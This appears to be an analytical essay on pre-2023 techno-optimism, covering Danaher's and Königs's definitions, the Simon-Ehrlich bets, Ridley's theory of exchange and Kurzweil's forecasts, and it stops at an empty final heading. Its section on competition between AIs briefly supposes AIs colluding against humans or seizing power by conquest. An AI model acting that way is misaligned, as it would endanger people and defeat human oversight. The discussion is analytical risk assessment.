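# Techno-optimism before 2023: Simon, Ridley, Pinker, Diamandis and Kurzweil

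## What techno-optimism meant before 2023

Techno-optimism is the view that technology as a whole does, or will do, much more good than harm. Oxford University Press' *A Critical Attitude to Technology*, a summary of a textbook chapter, describes optimists who admit that some technologies have brought no benefit. They still think that people are far better off today than ever before, largely because of technical innovation, and that more innovation can solve many of the problems people still face. Critics generally accept that living conditions have improved, but they doubt that people are *much* better off than their ancestors or that new technology can repair the damage older technology has done. Others reject the general question and judge each technology separately.

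### Five writers

The best-known books in this vein come from five writers. The American economist Julian Simon published *The Ultimate Resource 2* (1996), an enlarged edition of his 1981 book challenging common fears about population growth and scarce resources. The British science writer Matt Ridley adapted part of *The Rational Optimist* for the American magazine *Reason* as *Ideas Having Sex* (2010). The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker defended the ideals of the eighteenth-century Enlightenment in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). The American inventor and computer scientist Ray Kurzweil used the word "Singularity" in the title of his main book to mean a period, beginning in about 2045, when he expects machine intelligence to transform human life beyond recognition. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who founded the X Prize contests for inventors, wrote with the journalist Steven Kotler.

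| Writer | Main book | What drives progress | Present or future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) | Human imagination | Both |
| Ridley | *The Rational Optimist* (2010) | Exchange of goods and ideas | Both |
| Kurzweil | *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | Information technologies that improve exponentially, because each generation helps to build the next | Future |
| Diamandis, with Kotler | *Abundance* (2012) | Exponentially improving technologies | Future |
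| Pinker | *Enlightenment Now* (2018) | Reason, science and humanism | Mainly present |

Journalists used other labels for some of these people. In *Is the world really better than ever?*, George Eaton (2018) described a global movement of "new optimists" and named Ridley as one of its foremost advocates.

The last column of the table separates present optimism from future optimism. Present optimism is the claim that life is already good, or much better than it was, largely because of technology. Future optimism is the claim that technology will make life much better than it is now. A person can hold either one alone, believing for example that life is better than ever but about to collapse, or that it is wretched now but about to improve enormously.

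### Danaher's definition

In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher tried to give the term a precise meaning, since few of the view's critics or defenders had analysed it. Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that good does or will prevail over bad, and that technology plays a key role in this. A stance, a notion Danaher takes from Paul Prescott's work on pessimism, is a set of beliefs and attitudes that a person stays committed to over time. "Technology" covers all of a society's technological production, because optimism about the mobile phone alone would be much less interesting.

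The word "prevails" makes the definition demanding, because it requires the world to be good on balance. Danaher rejects a looser test, on which an optimist need only think that things are improving. If a very bad world stayed very bad but everyone got one more ice cream a week, it would have improved slightly, but nobody would have gained a reason for optimism. Danaher thinks requiring a *substantial* improvement does not help much, because any cut-off, such as ten or a hundred times better, looks arbitrary unless it is tied to the point where good starts to outweigh bad.

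Techno-optimists differ over how far good outweighs bad, how sure they are of it, and how much of the credit goes to technology. Danaher illustrates these differences with three forms of techno-optimism. In the strong form, good will certainly prevail by a wide margin, and technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. In the moderate form, good will more likely than not prevail by a moderate margin, and technology is important to the result. In the weak form, good may prevail by a slim margin, and technology is an important but not decisive factor. People can also mix these forms, for example by thinking that technology could make the future superb but probably won't.

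Whatever the form, a techno-optimist has to defend four premises. Danaher shows how they fit together with material from Pinker, which makes a short argument about the present:

1. Facts: over the past 250 to 300 years people have come to live longer, fewer children die, and hunger and infectious disease have declined.
2. Values: long life, the survival of children, and freedom from hunger and disease are proper measures of whether the world is good.
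3. Evaluation: judged by those measures, the facts show that good now outweighs bad.
4. Technology: better farming methods did much to reduce hunger, and better medicine did much to reduce child deaths and disease.

If all four hold, techno-optimism about the present is the correct stance. The evaluation is hard to establish because the facts in the list describe a change, and a world that has improved greatly from a terrible starting point may still not be good on balance. Critics can also dispute the values. Someone who prizes a life of simple pleasures may see little gain in higher incomes and a wider choice of goods. Optimists usually reply with what Danaher calls "pluralistic overwhelm", showing improvement on so many measures that a critic must either concede the point or deny that anything has value.

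### Present and future optimists

Danaher classes Pinker and Ridley as present optimists, and Kurzweil, Diamandis and Kotler as future optimists. Simon is on neither list, and Danaher cites him only for the argument that growth can continue when a particular resource runs short, because growth depends on new ideas, which have no natural limit.

Danaher recognises that the sorting is rough. Present optimists tend to expect further progress too, but many of them regard the gains as fragile, and they often want to protect the present more than to transform it. Pinker comes close to this description. Pacific Standard's *Steven Pinker’s Radical Brand of ‘Contingent Optimism’* presents him as thinking that life can keep improving if people embrace science, while leaving open whether they will. Ridley fits less well, because he writes that stagnation is "impossible" in a world where people exchange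 ideas freely. Apart from the condition about free exchange, this claim about the future has the certainty of Danaher's strong form.

Future optimists can be gloomy about the present. Danaher discusses Kurzweil, Diamandis and Kotler together with the transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Some transhumanists consider the current human condition bad because people age and die.

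### Why Danaher defends only a modest form

If Pinker or Ridley has overlooked awkward facts about the present, critics can collect better data, but nobody can collect data on technologies that do not exist yet. Danaher draws here on Michael Keary, who criticised climate modellers for assuming that technology will improve smoothly. Past innovation came in bursts, and some breakthroughs were pure luck. Danaher considers this unpredictability the most serious objection to techno-optimism and thinks that, in a sense, no one can refute it. It counts just as much against confident pessimism about the future.

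One of the weaker objections is that people get used to every improvement and then want more, so they are never satisfied. Danaher replies that this may be true of felt happiness but not of most other goods. A person who lives to 150 has still gained something over a person who dies at 70, even if long life has come to seem ordinary.

The environmental objection is harder to dismiss. Optimists point out that manufacturers now use less material per item. The first aluminium drinks cans, in the 1950s, weighed 85 grams each, compared with 12.75 grams by 2011. Critics answer that total use of a material can still rise, and that total carbon emissions have kept rising. Danaher leaves this dispute open, noting that optimism need not depend on traditional economic growth.

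Danaher also largely concedes that machines alone are not enough. People can put technology to terrible uses, as nuclear weapons show, and inventions depend on institutions to generate ideas, choose among them and put them into practice. The institutions that now choose among ideas do not directly select those that would make good prevail, although Danaher allows that there is some rough correlation. Markets favour ideas that make a profit, democracies favour what the majority prefers, scientific institutions favour results that other researchers can replicate, and regulators check ideas against official rules.

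In the form of techno-optimism that Danaher does defend, it is at least possible that technology will help good prevail, and whether it does depends partly on the goals people choose and the institutions they build. People who believe they can influence the outcome are more likely to try, so Danaher argues that they should cultivate this belief and act on it.

The claim about belief is the weakest part of Danaher's argument. Danaher supports it with psychological studies, some of which found that patients with HIV or breast cancer tended to do better if they believed they could influence how things went. Those patients could change their own habits, but one citizen's confidence has far less effect on the course of technology, and Danaher cites no comparable evidence about whole societies. Confidence can also make people complacent, which is why Danaher insists that the belief must lead to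 action.

### Königs's definition and the risk of extinction

Peter Königs (2022) soon replied to Danaher's definition in the same journal with *What is Techno-Optimism?*, arguing that an optimist need only expect technology to make things better. Someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world a much better place is surely a techno-optimist, even if they have never wondered whether good outweighs bad overall. Danaher's threshold seems even stranger for a single technology, since a person can be optimistic about gene editing without supposing that it will tip the balance of good and bad in the world.

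These examples do not settle the matter, because they appeal to ordinary speech, which Danaher had set out to improve on. Königs has a better argument, based on why people ask the question. They want to know whether to be optimistic about technology because they have to decide whether to speed it up, regulate it or stop it. To decide, they need to know whether technology is likely to make things better or worse, but they do not need to know the overall balance of good and bad in the universe.

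Nobody knows for certain what a technology will do, so Königs refines the definition to say that a techno-optimist believes technology's "impact/probability distribution" is favourable. This distribution covers all the possible outcomes, how good or bad each would be, and how likely each is. It is favourable if people should prefer the arrival of the technology to the status quo. Under this definition, though, a person who expects technology to bring one more ice cream a week, at no risk, would count as an optimist. The everyday meaning avoids this problem by requiring *much* more good than harm.

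Königs tests the definition on a technology with about an 80% chance of a net benefit and about a 20% chance of causing human extinction. Someone who accepts those figures thinks the technology will probably make life better, but Königs calls this person a pessimist about it because a one-in-five chance of extinction is enough to make the whole distribution of outcomes unfavourable. If someone professed optimism about AI and added that it had only a 20% chance of destroying civilisation, listeners would take the remark for a cynical joke.

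Königs gives no formula, but a simple calculation shows how a small chance of extinction can outweigh a large chance of benefit. Let *B* be the value of the benefit and *L* the loss from extinction, both measured against the status quo. With an 80% chance of the benefit and a 20% chance of extinction, the expected value of going ahead is 0.8*B* − 0.2*L*, which is positive only if *B* is more than a quarter of *L*. Few benefits are worth nearly a quarter of what extinction would destroy. More generally, if the chance of extinction is *p* and the benefit otherwise follows, going ahead has a positive expected value only when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). If extinction would be a thousand times as bad as the benefit is good, the risk must be below about one in a thousand.

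The size of *L* is a moral question because it depends on whether one counts only people alive today or also the generations who would never be born. The comparison also changes if the status quo carries serious dangers that the new technology might remove. Königs accepts that many real cases are much harder to judge than this one.

Danaher's four-premise argument, applied literally, can lead to the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It requires that good will *probably* prevail with technology's help, so an 80% chance of a benefit large enough to carry the world past the threshold satisfies it. Königs's definition is more useful for technologies that might end in catastrophe. It also allows a person to be optimistic about technology as a whole and pessimistic about AI.

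Königs asks how small the risk of extinction would have to be before people should welcome superintelligent AI, but leaves the question open. A superintelligent AI is much more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers or users did not intend.

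In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which made "techno-optimist" the label of a faction that favours free markets and faster technological development and counts talk of "existential risk" among its enemies. One critic, Dave Karpf, called it a "political project". The manifesto names Simon, Ridley and Kurzweil among its "patron saints", but not Pinker, Diamandis or Kotler.

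## Julian Simon and Matt Ridley: human ingenuity, resources and trade

Simon and Ridley both credit progress to human ingenuity. Simon thought shortages push people to invent, so a growing population need not run out of anything important. Ridley puts more weight on trade, which lets people specialise and combine their ideas. Simon's theory is easier to test because it includes a claim about prices.

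### Simon's theory of shortages

In the conclusion to *The Ultimate Resource*, Simon sets out the theory as a sequence:

1. Population and incomes grow, so people want more of a natural resource.
2. The resource becomes scarcer for a time, and its price rises.
3. The higher price gives inventors and businesses a reason to look for new supplies or substitutes.
4. Many of them fail, at their own cost, but a few succeed.
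5. The price falls below its original level, and people end up better off than if the shortage had never happened.

The last step is the boldest, and Simon's reason for it is that knowledge remains useful after the shortage that prompted it has ended, and benefits many people besides those who found it. People moved from burning wood to coal, then to oil and nuclear power, and kept what they had learned at each stage. Simon also argues that humans must create more than they use, because otherwise the species would have died out long ago. This argument is weak, since it shows only that people have not yet used up what they need.

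Simon measured scarcity by price because he thought estimates of the ore left in the ground were irrelevant. Buyers want what copper does, such as carrying electricity, and other materials can sometimes do the same job. If that service keeps getting cheaper, copper is becoming less scarce in the economic sense, however much ore remains.

Simon called people the ultimate resource because raw materials are useless until somebody knows how to find and use them. In *Population Growth, Natural Resources, and Future Generations*, he imagines Alpha Crusoe alone on an island. When a second settler, Gamma, arrives, copper costs Alpha more at first. Later generations gain because the extra demand makes better methods worth finding and there is a second person to look for them.

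### The bet with Paul Ehrlich

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, by contrast, predicted mass starvation in *The Population Bomb* (1968) and thought growing demand would make minerals much more expensive. Simon offered to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials outside government control would not rise in the long run, and he let his opponent choose the materials and the date.

Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each on 29 September 1980. Ten years later the two sides would compare the inflation-adjusted price of the same quantities. Simon would pay the difference if it had risen, and Ehrlich would pay if it had fallen.

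World population grew from 4.4 billion to 5.3 billion over the decade, but Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021) reports that the price of the basket rose only from $1,000 to $1,003.93. Prices in general rose by 57.4%, so a basket that kept pace with inflation would have cost about $1,574. The real price therefore fell by about 36%. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, which is the difference between the inflation-adjusted price and the actual price in 1990 dollars if inflation was 58%. People sometimes misread that sum as a 58% fall in price.

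The prices of tin and tungsten each fell by more than 60%, accounting for about two-thirds of the drop. Tin fits Simon's theory well. High prices in the late 1970s encouraged new mining in Brazil, which was producing about a quarter of the world's tin by the end of the 1980s, and manufacturers switched to aluminium and plastic packaging. But Simon was also lucky with the timing. An international agreement had propped up the price by keeping tin off the market, until its managers ran out of money. The price then fell from $5.50 a pound in October 1985 to $2.50 in March 1986. Ehrlich would probably have owed Simon less if the money had lasted until 1990.

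### Was Simon lucky?

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007, using the same five metals. Ehrlich would have won in 61.2% of the 98 periods, with an average return of 10.5%. The 1980s were among the 15 worst periods for him. Over 25-year periods, he would have won 59% of the time, with an average return of 13.8%.

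Simon's victory is therefore poor evidence for his theory. Metal prices swing with recessions, wars, cartels and speculation, and these swings can easily hide a slow change in scarcity over ten years. The retest's 98 periods provide less information than 98 separate ones would, because most of them overlap. For example, 1900–1910 and 1901–1911 share nine years.

These results also give Ehrlich's theory little support. If growing scarcity pushed prices up steadily, a return of 10.5% over ten years would compound to about 28% over 25 years, but Kiel and colleagues found less than half of that. The rules also favour Ehrlich when prices swing widely. If one metal doubles in price while another halves, a bettor who put $200 into each now has $400 and $100. That is a gain of 25%, which would disappear if both prices returned to where they started.

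This may partly explain why Hannah Ritchie got a more even result in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). When Ritchie tested the metals separately, each man would have won about half the time. Real prices have changed little overall since 1900, with chromium a possible exception, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as it did then and 250 times as much nickel. Ritchie concludes that the long-run data fit Simon's view better than Ehrlich's.

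The view that Simon won his bet with Ehrlich by luck still has support. Emmett and Grabowski's *Better lucky than good* (2022) treats the five metals as an investment portfolio and finds that, with careful selection, Ehrlich should win more often than not.

Simon does better when researchers measure prices in hours of work. This "time price" is the money price divided by the hourly wage. HumanProgress' *Luck or insight?* describes a retest by Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy covering 110 ten-year periods from 1900 to 2019. The IEA's *Luck or insight?* reports their estimate that the five metals became 1.75% more abundant each year relative to the labour needed to buy them. At that rate, the amount of metal an hour's work can buy doubles about every 40 years. The Mackinac Center summarises results from Michael Cox and Richard Alm, who found that Ehrlich would have won in inflation-adjusted dollars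 if the bet had run until 2007 or 2011, but that Simon would have won in hours of work in every year up to 2015.

Time prices measure how easily workers can afford metal, while real prices measure whether metal is becoming harder to supply relative to other goods. If copper's real price stays flat while real wages double, its time price halves, even though copper is no cheaper compared with other goods. Simon offered to bet that costs would not rise in the long run, and that prediction holds up fairly well on both measures. But the real prices of these metals have been roughly flat for more than a century, so his claim that prices have fallen "by all reasonable measures" does not hold up.

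Simon lost a later bet. In 1996 he wagered $1,000 with David South, a forestry professor, that the real price of timber would fall over five years. He paid South the following year because he no longer expected to win.

### The bet Simon refused

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet of $1,000 on each of 15 trends they expected to worsen by 2004. They predicted higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide, less cropland per person, less virgin tropical forest, more deaths from AIDS and a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity. According to Econlib (2008), the Ehrlichs called bets "a poor way to settle disputes about the human future" but hoped this one would expose Simon as a blusterer.

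Simon refused the bet because he preferred direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy and food supply. He compared his position to betting that athletes would do better at the next Olympics, and said his opponents wanted to bet on the condition of the track.

Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out who would have won the bets. According to Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, they found that by 2004 Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. With later data, the score was nine to three, again with three uncertain. AIDS deaths, for example, rose as predicted and then fell sharply.

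Simon would have won on nearly all of his preferred measures. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 a decade later and 72.6 by 2018. People also ate more fish per head, counting farmed fish. Only skin cancer rates got slightly worse. Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events largely vindicated Simon's optimism.

Simon's refusal to bet was reasonable for some of the 15 trends. Less cropland per person may simply mean that farmers grow more on each hectare. But AIDS deaths are a direct measure of human welfare, and Simon would have lost that bet. In his March 1996 article in *Resources and Population*, he offered to bet that any trend in material welfare would improve, with his opponent free to choose the trend, the country and the year. He would have lost to anyone who chose life expectancy in South Africa in 2004.

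### Can growth continue on a finite planet?

Ehrlich did not change his mind after losing the bet. Donella Meadows recounts that he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the 10th floor. Ehrlich still expected metal prices to rise eventually, but he worried more about the planet's declining capacity to absorb the damage people do.

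Simon argued that resources are not finite in any useful economic sense, in reply to the objection that people cannot use more and more of a metal for ever because the Earth contains a fixed amount of it. The Cato Institute's *Natural Resources Aren't Finite* gives his reasoning for copper. People can use it more efficiently, recycle it, replace it or one day fetch it from beyond the Earth, so nobody can calculate the total service it will provide. Simon compares this quantity to the number of points in a one-inch line, which nobody can count either.

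Simon's comparison with a line does not prove his point, because a line can contain infinitely many points and still be only an inch long. Copper production has grown about 40-fold since 1900, or roughly 3% a year. At that pace, miners would be producing 1,600 times as much as they do now in another 240 years or so. Production cannot grow like that indefinitely, so in the very long run people would have to keep getting more value from each tonne. Simon's focus on services allows for this, but past prices cannot show that the value per tonne can rise without limit. He acknowledges that nobody can test scientifically whether to think of the world as a closed or an open system.

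Ehrlich's worry about environmental damage is more serious because Simon's mechanism depends on prices. A copper shortage raises the price of copper, which leads people to look for alternatives. But no price rises automatically when factories add carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, so nobody has the same reason to look for a solution. Simon accepted that people should pay the full cost they impose on others, and that governments must sometimes make sure they do. A carbon tax fits that principle, although Simon listed global warming among environmental "scares".

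### The scarcity of people

Simon noticed one important exception to the trend towards abundance, which was that people were getting scarcer. He measured their scarcity by price, as he did with copper. Wages were rising all over the world, so hiring a driver or a cook cost more even though there were more people than ever.

Higher wages benefit workers, but they point to a problem for a theory that relies on people to supply solutions. In *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, Kenny (2023) accepts that natural resources have not held back growth, and reports that the time needed to earn a basket of 50 commodities fell by 72% between 1980 and 2018. But richer and better-educated parents have fewer children, so the world is producing fewer potential inventors. Each researcher also seems to achieve less, because it takes longer to learn what is already known and new discoveries require larger teams.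 Kenny expects technological progress to slow as a result, although he sees no reason to panic.

Simon thought that paying engineers to solve problems produces solutions about as predictably as feeding cows produces milk. Individual lines of research may stop producing results, but new fields open, and earlier discoveries make later ones easier. A graduate student can now do things that the best economists of the seventeenth century could not. This explains why research need not stop, but it does not show that progress will continue at its present pace with fewer researchers. Kenny suggests giving more of the world's people the chance to innovate, and also considers whether AI could help.

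### Ridley's theory of exchange

In *The Rational Optimist*, Ridley argues that prosperity grew because people began to exchange things and then ideas. Having many clever people is not enough if they never learn from one another. Other animals share food within families, and some trade food for sex, but Ridley knows of no other animal that swaps one object for a different one with an unrelated animal.

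Exchange allows people to specialise. Ridley often appeals to David Ricardo, the economist who explained in 1817 why countries gain from trade. In Ricardo's example, England needs the labour of 100 people to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine. Portugal needs 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Portugal is better at both, yet both countries gain if England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine. Together they then need 360 workers to make two units of each product, instead of the 390 they would need without trade.

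Ridley (2015) extends this reasoning from goods to knowledge in *Among The Machines, Not Within The Machines*. He notes that making a pencil takes thousands of people, none of whom knows how to do the whole job. Ideas also combine to make new ones, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Neanderthals had large brains but, in Ridley's account, remained hunter-gatherers at the mercy of their surroundings because they did not form networks for sharing knowledge.

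If this is right, open trade matters more to progress than individual genius. Ridley has become less confident that governments will allow it. In an interview for the Hoover Institution (2024), he said his optimism about what people could achieve by 2050 was matched by "growing pessimism about how much of it we'll prevent", mainly through protectionism and excessive regulation.

In the same interview, Ridley admitted he had been "too starry eyed" about social media, which he had expected to help people understand one another's views. He now thinks it has made societies more polarised, much as printing contributed to wars and radio helped dictators. His theory explains well why connected people produce more ideas, but it does not show that the good ideas will spread fastest.

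### Who benefits from innovation?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson object that technology does not automatically benefit everyone. MIT Sloan's *What is techno-optimism?* describes their example of the Industrial Revolution, when British factory and mine owners operated almost unchecked, few people could vote, unions were illegal and children pushed coal carts. Workers eventually benefited, but Johnson says this took "a complete change in the institutional fabric of British society".

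Simon and Ridley take institutions into account. Simon called a country's political and economic system the crucial influence on how fast it develops. He compared North and South Korea, East and West Germany, and China and Taiwan. Each pair began with a similar culture and population growth, but the countries with state-run economies did much worse. Simon and Ridley disagree with Acemoglu and Johnson about which institutions matter. They emphasise property rights and free markets, which encourage people to invent and trade, while Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise votes, unions and other ways for ordinary people to claim a share.

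Ridley replies to critics who raise inequality that poor countries have been growing faster than rich ones. When he was born, in 1958, about half of the world lived in extreme poverty, compared with about 9% now. This is strong evidence against the idea that only the rich have benefited, but it does not answer Acemoglu and Johnson's question of what turned new technology into better lives for the workers who used it. Danaher's point that institutions determine which inventions people adopt raises the same difficulty. Free exchange may be necessary for progress, but the British example suggests that it can leave many people waiting a long time for the benefits.

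### Would competition between AIs protect humans?

Simon died in 1998 and seems to have written nothing about AI. His theory is of little use for judging technologies that might cause a catastrophe. He thought people need not worry much about running out of a mineral because shortages develop slowly, do not kill anyone and leave time to find substitutes. An AI disaster might leave no time to learn from mistakes.

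Ridley first approached AI through his theory of exchange. In his 2015 essay he wrote that single computers had been disappointing, that the Internet was "the true machine intelligence", and that the most radical advances might come from blockchains, the shared digital records behind cryptocurrencies. He did not mention any dangers. His suggestion about blockchains has aged badly, since the large language models that followed did not use them. But those models did learn from vast amounts of text that people had shared online, which fits Ridley's view of intelligence as collective.

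In a 2023 column for The Spectator, Ridley called the danger of AI going rogue "still fairly remote" and described risky research on viruses as a far more immediate threat. The threat from AI could still be serious even if the threat from viruses is greater. Ridley believes that Covid probably began with a laboratory leak, which other scientists dispute. Although he defends free innovation, he supports controls on at least one technology, as he agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that governments should coordinate more to prevent engineered pandemics.

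A year later, in the Hoover interview, he worried that chatbots' false statements would end up in their successors' training data, though he doubted this would lead to a "technology death spiral".

At a London conference in 2026, Ridley gave a broader reason for optimism, according to *Ridley*, the Rational Optimist Society's admiring account of the talk. He argued that people should think of AI as "them" rather than "it". He expects an ecosystem of many AIs that keep one another in check. Similarly, in nature, viruses and sharks kill people, but no single species takes over, because each has rivals and enemies.

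If many AIs have similar abilities and different goals, they may resist any one that tries to seize power, and people can use some of them to monitor the rest. But AIs built in the same way may share the same faults, or cooperate against human interests. Competing developers may also skip safety checks to release products sooner.

Nature is not a reassuring model either, because competition between species does not protect any particular one, and most species that ever lived are now extinct. Ridley himself argues that humans came to dominate the world because they learned to exchange and specialise, while Neanderthals did not. AIs that exchange ideas and divide up work among themselves might gain a similar advantage over humans. Ridley's fear of laboratory viruses also supports this concern, because they are man-made organisms that natural checks might not contain.

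Ricardo's argument shows that even a much more capable partner can gain from trade, but it does not guarantee that the weaker side, in this case humans, will earn enough to live on. It also assumes that both sides prefer trading to taking. Ridley recognises that this assumption can fail. In the Hoover interview he recalled that Japan's leaders debated before the Second World War whether to obtain what they needed by trade or by conquest, and that rising protectionism helped those who favoured conquest. An AI far more powerful than humans would risk less by choosing conquest than Japan did.

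## Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis: exponential technology

Simon thought people would invent their way out of shortages, but he did not try to predict when particular inventions would arrive. Kurzweil believes progress in computing follows a curve that forecasters can extend for decades, and he has used it to predict when human-level AI and the Singularity will arrive. Diamandis and Kotler apply similar reasoning to water, food and energy.

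### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil claims that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones. In a 2017 conversation, published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he limited the law to the price, performance and capacity of information technologies, in which he includes genetic sequencing.

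Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gives a simple model of how this works. *V* is the computing power that a given sum of money buys, and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The model has two assumptions:

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: *V* = *c*₁*W*.
2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. Anything that grows at a rate proportional to its size grows exponentially, so *W* = *W*₀e^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*), where *W*₀ is the knowledge people started with. Computing power grows at the same exponential rate.

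Kurzweil then adds spending to the model. As computers become more useful, people spend more on improving them, so the rate of growth itself rises. By his reading of the historical data, computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it, and every year by 2005.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the second assumption. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, as Kenny suspects, knowledge will grow more slowly. If it grew at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power, for example, it would increase roughly with the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last. Kurzweil also calculates that if the feedback were stronger than he assumes, knowledge would become infinite on a particular date, which he finds hard to imagine in a world with limited matter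 and energy.

### Why exponential growth looks sudden

Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with a story about a man who wants to stop lily pads from covering his lake. The pads double every few days, but after he has watched for months, they still cover less than 1% of the water, so he goes on holiday. When he returns a few weeks later, they have covered the whole lake and killed his fish.

If the pads double every three days and start at 0.8% of the lake, they cover about 6% after nine days, 50% after 18 and all of it after 21. Their growth rate is constant, but they cover half the lake in the last three days.

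Kurzweil says critics of the Human Genome Project made the same mistake as the lake owner. After seven years researchers had collected 1% of the genome, and the critics expected the rest to take centuries. Kurzweil thought the work was almost done, because 1% is only seven doublings from 100%, and by his account the project finished seven years later. This reasoning works only while the doubling continues, and the lily pads stop spreading when they reach the shore.

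### The dates: 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimates that a computer needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do what a human brain does. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023. He expected engineers to develop the necessary software by the mid-2020s with the help of detailed brain scans. Computers would then pass the Turing test by 2029, a date he has given since 1999. In this test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

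Kurzweil derived the 2045 date from a separate calculation. He estimated that ten billion human brains would together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s, when the world would be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing. Since $1 trillion is a billion times $1,000, one year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

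The date is approximate. A formula in the appendix to the same book gives about 2049 as the year when $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A more serious problem is that a billion times as many calculations need not produce a billion times as much intelligence. Kurzweil has not moved either date. He still expects human intelligence to grow as much as a million-fold by 2045, according to itmania.hu's September 2026 news report in Hungarian, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

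### How accurate has Kurzweil been?

Diamandis (2026), in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, credits Kurzweil with 86% accuracy. Kurzweil reached the same figure in 2010 when he marked his own predictions for 2009, counting 127 out of 147 as correct or nearly so. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge about a hundred predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They rated about half false and only about a quarter true or mostly true. The two assessments cover different years, so comparing them does not show how much Kurzweil favoured himself, but marking his own predictions did let him decide what the vaguer ones meant.

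His hardware forecast for 2023 was too optimistic. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card on sale that year for about $1,600, performs roughly 8 × 10¹³ standard calculations per second. At that price, $1,000 bought about 1/200 of the computing power Kurzweil had predicted, or perhaps 1/25 if measured by the less precise arithmetic that AI systems can use.

He did worse on biology and manufacturing. In 2005 he expected that scientists would understand every region of the brain within two decades, and that tiny robots would scan brains from the inside during the 2020s. He also thought factories in the 2020s would be able to make almost any product from cheap raw materials. The first deadline has passed, and the other two forecasts look far from coming true.

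One of his medical forecasts was closer. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within 50 years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil said it would take five to ten years. The weight-loss drug Wegovy reached the American market 18 years after the conference, though it works mainly by making people want less food.

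Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has held up much better. By his account, experts at a Stanford conference held in response to his 1999 book expected it to take hundreds of years, and a quarter of them thought it would never happen. The consensus at later conferences fell to 50 years in 2006 and to between 20 and 30 in 2017. By late 2026, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so 2029 looks far more reasonable than it did to most of the experts at those conferences.

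The cost of AI has fallen even faster than Kurzweil's law implies. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, which means it halves roughly every three months. Kurzweil expected prices to halve every year. On one PhD-level science test, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. These figures support his claim about prices, but they don't show how soon AI will be able to do things it can't do now.

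### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out demanding rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each candidate. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

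Computers have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) describes a study in which judges took OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. But the conversations were short, and even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled the judges 23% of the time. A judge with two hours has many more chances to detect a machine.

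The bet is still open in December 2026. In 2025, the page for *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) on the forecasting site Metaculus recorded a combined 85% chance that Kurzweil would win, based on forecasts from 525 people.

Kurzweil could lose even if computers are at least as intelligent as people, because a machine that can answer questions no human could would have to hide that ability to pass as human. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a Cambridge University research centre, says researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. Kurzweil still called it a valid test of the full range of human intelligence in 2017.

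### Can the curve continue?

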